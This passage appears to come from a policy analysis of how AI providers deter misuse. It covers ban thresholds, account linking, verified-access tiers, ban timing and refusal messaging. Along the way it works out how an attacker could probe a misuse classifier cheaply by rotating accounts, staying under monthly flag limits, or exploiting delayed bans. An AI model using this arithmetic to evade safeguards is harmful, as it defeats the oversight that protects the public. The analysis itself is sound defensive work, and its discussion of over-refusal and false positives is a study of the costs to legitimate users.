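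A lower ban limit makes the attack more expensive but also catches more innocent users. Suppose the provider has a million ordinary users who average 1.5 false positives a month, and 10,000 security professionals who average 15. For people who send 300 requests a month, those are false positive rates of 0.5% and 5%. If flags occur independently and the count restarts every month, the limit has these effects:

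| Flags before a ban | Attacker's cost with $50 accounts | Attacker's cost with $1,000 identities | Ordinary users who reach the limit each month | Professionals who reach the limit each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | About 18,600 | About 9,990 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | About 4 | About 9,300 |
| 20 | $25,000 | $500,000 | Almost none | About 1,250 |
| 40 | $12,500 | $250,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

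Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 doubles the attacker's cost, but more than seven times as many innocent professionals reach it. Real flags also come in clusters. One project can trigger dozens in an afternoon, so even a limit of 40 would catch some innocent people. The provider therefore has an employee read the flagged conversations before banning anyone. At ten minutes per person, reviewing the 1,250 professionals who reach a limit of 20 would take about 208 hours a month.

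Under the same assumptions, the refusal charge looks hard to justify. Innocent users would trigger 1.65 million false positives a month and pay $33,000 for them, while the attacker would pay only $200 more.

Restarting the count every month also lets a patient attacker avoid the limit. With 50 accounts and 19 flags a month on each, they could make 10,000 flagged queries in 11 months for $2,500 and never lose an account. But if flags never expired, an ordinary user would reach the limit of 20 in a little over a year. The provider therefore keeps the monthly count and has an employee review any account that comes close to the limit several months in a row.

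### Links between accounts

The $25,000 figure assumes that the provider never links a new account to banned ones. If it recognised half the attacker's new accounts and closed them before use, the attacker would have to buy 1,000, for $50,000. If it recognised nine in ten, the cost would be $250,000. Better detection of returning users can therefore raise an attacker's cost as much as a stricter limit, without lowering the number of flags an innocent user may collect.

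Missed links can also undo the benefit of verification. If an attacker could open ten accounts with one $1,000 identity before the provider noticed, they would need only 50 identities, and the cost would fall from $500,000 to $50,000.

Linking accounts also produces false positives, because unrelated people share networks and services. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes suspicious requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life-science researchers. A provider that banned everyone on such a platform would cut off many legitimate scientists.

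### Verified access in 2026

Verification raises the attacker's cost to $500,000 only if the attacker cannot do the same probing from a $50 account. So the provider needs two boundaries in its most dangerous subjects. It blocks a broad area, with a wide safety margin, for unverified users and a narrower area for verified users. An attacker then has to use up verified identities to probe the narrower boundary.

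OpenAI and Anthropic already have programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing. Only Red users get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

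| Anthropic's tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

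Approved users also get better ways to contest a block. In an email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) invites verified organisations to submit suspected false positives and promises that its team will review the specific block. It makes no such promise to ordinary users who report a flag on Fable 5. OpenAI tells approved users to contact support if its system unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request. Both companies warn that approved users will still meet some blocks.

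Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. This is one case, and the newsletter suggests that published work tied to a named organisation may help an applicant.

Attackers have reason to steal verified accounts, so the companies also check how users protect them. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations in its lowest tier to replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys altogether. In the cost model, these rules help keep the price of an identity near $1,000, because an attacker who could use a careless employee's account would pay much less.

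The identity check can also act as an oracle, because a rejected applicant can change the application and try again. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts and lets people reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff will not give details about the checks behind a rejection and cannot overrule it. Each attempt takes far longer than rewording a prompt, so the provider in this example can accept the risk of telling applicants which document was missing or did not match. It keeps secret only the signs of forgery it looks for.

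### People who cannot or will not verify

Verification works badly for people without institutional backing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its higher cybersecurity tiers. Anthropic requires a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof to show that it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two certified testers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

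Access is harder to get in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI has offered its specialised biology model worldwide since September 2026, but only to eligible organisations, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic has opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals in the field. An amateur biologist or a student between universities may qualify for none of these.

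Others could qualify but do not want to identify themselves. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the checks that banks make on customers, and notes that researchers can no longer do offensive security work from an anonymous account. Individuals who apply to OpenAI must show government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, and by default it retains data from everyone in its programme to watch for misuse. A researcher who investigates a government's spyware might reasonably refuse to leave such a record.

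The provider can reduce these burdens. Wybitul suggests leaving the checks to outside companies that already verify identities. The provider would then need to store only the result, such as "works at a recognised laboratory", and not a passport scan. It could accept a reference from an established researcher in place of an employer's letter. It can also require verification only for the few subjects that need it, and give unverified users a less capable model for those subjects. Some legitimate people will still get worse service than equally trustworthy colleagues at large institutions, which is a reason to narrow the restricted subjects whenever better classifiers allow it.

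### When to delay a ban

Online game companies have often delayed bans so that they ban many cheaters at once. If a company banned each player as soon as it detected a cheating program, the program's author would learn which version the company could detect. After a delayed group ban, the author has to search through weeks of changes to find what led to detection.

When a misuse classifier's blocks are visible, however, the attacker learns from each one, so delaying the ban only allows more queries. Suppose the attacker makes 20 flagged queries a day on each account, and the provider bans accounts a week after the first flag. Each account then yields 140 flagged queries instead of 20. The attacker needs 72 accounts instead of 500, and the cost falls from $25,000 to $3,600.

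The provider therefore suspends an account as soon as it reaches the flag limit and keeps it suspended until an employee has read the conversations. This inconveniences innocent professionals for a day or two but stops the probing. Delay makes more sense for accounts that the provider finds through background monitoring, because those users have seen no blocks and would first learn of the detection from the ban. The provider can collect these accounts for up to a week and ban them together.

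But waiting can also hurt people. A fraudster could keep sending convincing messages for another week, and greater secrecy would not compensate the people who lost money. So the provider bans an account at once if it appears to be harming anyone, and delays only in cases such as a network of fake accounts that it has discovered before the owners have used it.

### How people react to a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each of 480 participants in the United States rated eight answers from a chatbot. Participants chose topics, then received a question and a motive to imagine for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or a person who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend others.

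Each participant saw four full answers and four replies that each held back in a different way. The researchers varied which topic went with which kind of reply, so that the effect of the topic would not be mistaken for the effect of the refusal. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings differed from those for a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
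|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Refusal that suggests a related topic | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.21 |

Giving a reason removed more than half of the loss in transparency, but only about a fifth of the loss in satisfaction and of the rise in frustration. People mostly minded not getting an answer, which suggests that a fallback to another model would please users more than a better-written notice, although Zheng and colleagues did not test a fallback.

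Participants liked the vague partial answer best. In it, the chatbot gave general information but left out the details the user wanted, without saying so. Participants still rated this answer about as transparent as a refusal with a reason. Such ratings are therefore a poor guide to a provider's honesty, and the provider in this example does not copy the method. It can give the same general information and say that it has left out the details, but the experiment does not show how people would rate that.

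The participants were also playing a role, so they had no work to finish and no account to lose. Their motive made almost no difference to the ratings. The results show that people prefer to be given a reason, but not whether a reason helps an innocent user complete a task or how much it helps an attacker.

### Making a category useful

The reasons in the experiment were full sentences about the request, but a classifier's notice may contain only a word such as "cybersecurity". A security engineer learns almost nothing from that word, since all their questions are about cybersecurity.

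A category is even less useful if the decision behind it is inconsistent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its introduction. They argue that providers should judge what a request would accomplish and give little weight to its stated purpose, which a malicious user can invent.

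One proposed property of a request is how much of an attack the model would carry out. Checking a company's code for common flaws contributes little. Writing a program that exploits the flaws contributes meaningfully, and finding targets on the internet and running the program against them completes most of the attack. The security experts who labelled sample requests disagreed only slightly about this property.

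The provider can build its categories on these steps. Instead of "cybersecurity", the notice could read: "We can help you find and fix flaws. Writing a working exploit requires verification." The engineer would then know what is available and how to get the rest. An attacker would learn the rule too, but could satisfy it only by asking for something less dangerous or by splitting the attack into smaller requests. The provider would have to judge those requests together to catch the attack. Linder and colleagues had experts label requests by hand, so the provider would still have to train a classifier to do it reliably.

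There are fewer such steps in biology, so a virologist gains little from a more precise category. The most useful part of the notice for them is the credential the provider requests.
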